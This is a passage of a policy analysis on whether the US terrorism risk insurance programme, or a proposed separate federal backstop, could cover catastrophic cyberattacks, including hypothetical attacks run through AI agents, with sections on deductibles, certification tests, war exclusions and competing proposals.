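Treasury must then use surcharges on commercial policies to recover 140 per cent of what it spent if insurers' own payments are below a threshold of $58.7 billion for 2026. If this were the year's only certified loss, policyholders across the country, including companies that had declined terrorism cover, would pay $336 million.

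The deductible depends on all of an insurer's eligible premiums, not just those for cyber cover, so insurers with similar cyber business can face very different deductibles. The second row of this table uses the earlier example of an insurer that collects $30 million a year in premiums and loses $200 million in one shared event, assuming Treasury certifies the event and all the premiums are eligible.

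| Insurer's relevant premiums | Certified losses | Deductible | Government pays | Insurer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $500 million | $200 million | $240 million | $260 million |
| $30 million | $200 million | $6 million | $155.2 million | $44.8 million |
| $1 billion | $200 million | $200 million | Nothing | $200 million |

For the same loss, a small insurer that specializes in cyber gets a great deal of help and a large general insurer gets none. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep insurers solvent, but it does less to persuade large insurers, which sell most American cyber cover, to sell more of it.

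Some cyber policies are outside the programme because insurers write them as professional liability insurance, which is not eligible. Treasury estimates that these make up 11 per cent of the US cyber market by premium and thinks the true share is probably higher.

### Whether Congress has renewed it

The programme expires on 31 December 2027. The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend it (Recamara 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*). The Senate passed its own version by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both versions would add seven years but differ on key thresholds (Rosanes 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). As far as is known, Congress had not settled these differences by early December,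 so the existing terms still apply.

Neither of the two bills would create a separate programme for cyber losses, according to Treasury's description of them in June. The House bill would speed up certification, according to Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*. Treasury would have to announce within 30 days of an event that it was considering certification, and decide within 90 days of the announcement. A House committee voted 49 to 2 against an amendment that would have cut the government's share from 80 to 70 per cent.

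The deadline would help insurers and their customers plan, but it could come too soon after a cyberattack. If the July campaign had hit American companies and ended on 4 July, as Tenable's dates suggest, Treasury would have had to decide by about 1 November. By early December, nobody had publicly identified the attack's operator.

### Whether an attack by AI agents could qualify

To certify an event, the Treasury secretary must find that it was violent or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure and caused damage in the United States. One or more individuals must have committed it to coerce the American population or to influence the government by coercion. It must also have caused at least $5 million in property and casualty insurance losses.

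The use of AI agents should not prevent certification, because their operator is an individual. A foreign state's involvement does not rule out certification either, unless the attack is part of a war that Congress has declared.

The other tests are harder to meet. A data breach may not be violent or dangerous, according to *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act*, Naamane's (2025) statement for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Ransomware gangs may want only money. Damage to an American company's server abroad might not count as damage in the United States.

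If agents copied a US energy company's personnel files, as in the earlier $12 million example, the theft would probably fail the test of danger. It would almost certainly fail the test of coercion, because a spy trying to go unnoticed is not trying to coerce anyone. If the agents instead shut down the power in several states, and their operator demanded that Washington stop selling arms to Taiwan, the attack could meet every test, even if the agents had chosen all the steps themselves.

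Many attacks would fall between these two. If hackers cut off the power and made no demand, Treasury would have to infer their motive, which is difficult without knowing who they are. In a comment that Treasury quotes, the American Academy of Actuaries (2026) expects "a great deal of uncertainty" about whether the law would apply to a major cyberattack, partly because identifying the attackers may take a long time.

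### Why certification does not help with an excluded loss

The programme reimburses insurers for what they pay. Under Treasury's rules, "insured losses" do not include anything a policyholder must bear because of an exclusion, deductible or retention. If the strictest model clause, LMA 5564A, removed the energy company's cover, its insurer would have nothing to claim from the government.

The law does not seem to override such an exclusion. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover on terms that do not differ materially from those for other losses, so an exclusion that applies to every state-backed attack can presumably also apply to a terrorist one. The $5 million minimum for certification measures the size of the event, so excluded losses count towards it, and an attack could qualify partly because of losses that nobody will reimburse.

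Certification might even hurt some policyholders. If Treasury explained its decision by saying that a foreign state had ordered the attack, insurers could cite the statement as official evidence that their war exclusions apply.

Reimbursing insurers, as the terrorism programme does, would not help with state-driven attacks that policies exclude. This is a serious problem for Sarzen's suggestion that a cyber backstop would probably mirror that programme, because Sarzen is mainly worried about state-driven attacks. A backstop for the excluded losses would have to either pay the victims directly or require insurers to cover such attacks again, as Congress did with terrorism in 2002.

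### Proposals for a separate cyber backstop

In June 2022 the GAO recommended that Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly assess whether catastrophic cyberattacks on critical infrastructure warranted a federal insurance response. Both agreed. Treasury asked for public comments that September and held a conference in May 2024, but by April 2025 it had not said when it would finish the assessment. Naamane's statement in September 2025 still listed the recommendations as open.

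Treasury again did not recommend a backstop in its June 2026 report. Some commenters on the terrorism programme, including the energy insurer AEGIS, had asked for a separate cyber scheme. Treasury summarised the arguments and promised to keep monitoring the market.

The most detailed proposal was in *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a comment to Treasury from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American policy institute. The government would start paying once losses across the industry passed a set total, so nobody would have to certify an act of terrorism. Insurers would bear the first part of their losses and a small share of the rest, and the government would later recover its payments through surcharges. Insurers would also have to share anonymised data about attacks.

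Sarzen wants government help with state-driven losses that private insurers cannot bear, while FDD would limit the scheme to risks that insurers already cover. FDD argues that insurers cannot model cyber war, and that a government that wants to protect companies from it should sell the insurance itself or pay for the damage afterwards from general funds. But FDD wants war exclusions to apply only to major combat between states within a clear geographic area. Policies would then still cover a theft like the one in Taiwan even if a state had ordered it, and such losses could count towards the scheme's total.

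To argue that the market has failed, FDD compares the estimated $57 billion to $109 billion that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy in 2016 with about $3 billion of American insurance claims in 2023. The years do not match and the claims figure covers only domestic insurers, but these differences are too small to explain the gap. Many of the uninsured losses probably fell on companies with no cyber policy or too little cover. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for the Geneva Association, which represents the heads of insurance companies, finds that payouts cover close to 70 per cent of incident costs for small and medium-sized companies that have a policy. A backstop would narrow the gap only if it made cover cheap enough for more companies to buy it, and prices have already been falling for three years.

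Pain and Romanosky agree with Sarzen that some cyber risks are "simply uninsurable" because the possible losses are too large or too uncertain. But a government backstop is not among their main priorities. They want insurers and governments to promote common security standards, and they support paying researchers to find software flaws and developing automated defences. These measures fit the July attack better than a backstop would, since the hackers exploited familiar kinds of flaws.

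Britain is having a similar debate. The British Insurance Brokers' Association proposed a government-backed cyber backstop in its 2026 manifesto, according to Insurance Times. Its deputy head of general insurance, Shaune Worrall, wants a pool that covers only the most extreme events and has very clear triggers. Pool Re, Britain's government-backed terrorism reinsurer, has covered physical damage from cyberterrorism since 2018, but that cover would not help a company whose records hackers had copied.

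### Whether a backstop is needed yet

Some commenters told Treasury that a cyber backstop would be premature. NAIC (2026), the association of state insurance regulators, sees no shortage of cyber cover like the one in terrorism cover after 2001. Falling prices support this view. FDD accepts that the market is active but argues that insurers hold back because one event could hit many customers at once.

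NAIC's point is persuasive for ordinary losses but less so for catastrophic ones, because a company can find plenty of cyber cover for sale and still have none for a state-backed attack on the power grid. Sarzen expects politicians to act only after a disaster. Waiting would give them better evidence about what to cover, but they would then have to design the scheme in a crisis.

### Security, cost and the definition of an event

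Critics worry that companies will spend less on security if they expect the government to pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. Supporters reply that insurers would still bear a large share of any loss. That gives insurers a reason to be careful, but a company with a full policy collects the same amount whether or not the government reimburses its insurer. Naamane and Sarzen both suggest tying help to security requirements, which would affect companies directly.

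Such requirements would be hard to enforce. FDD notes that insurers still rely mostly on what customers say about their own security and have not used claims to check whether customers kept their promises. A strict rule could also leave a company without cover because of one forgotten test server. Checking a few important measures before an attack would probably work better than looking for mistakes afterwards.

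Sarzen points out that the terrorism programme has not cost taxpayers money in more than 20 years. This is weak evidence of what a cyber scheme would cost, because Treasury has never certified an attack under it. Large cyber losses may be more common. In Treasury's model of a ransomware attack on an email provider, the losses of just 23 small insurers would pass the programme's $200 million trigger at least once every 20 to 50 years.

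After a moderately large event, surcharges on commercial policyholders would recover the government's costs, so taxpayers would not bear them. Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. The estimates it published totalled about $14.6 billion. The government would pay about $4.8 billion of that and later recover about $6.8 billion. In a much larger event, Treasury could choose not to recover everything, and taxpayers might then lose money. But a $100 billion cap like the terrorism programme's would limit combined payments from insurers and the government to 2 per cent of Sarzen's $5 trillion loss. A scheme that taxpayers can afford may therefore be far too small for the disaster Sarzen has in mind.

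A cyber scheme would also need to define what triggers federal payments. Under FDD's industry-wide total, nobody would have to prove who the attackers were or what they wanted, which helps because AI agents make both harder to establish. But FDD wants the government to pay only for linked losses, so someone would still have to decide which attacks were linked, as with Chubb's "single act". Counting all cyber losses in a year would avoid that decision, but the government might then have to pay after a bad year of unrelated attacks, whose losses insurers could have covered by charging higher premiums.
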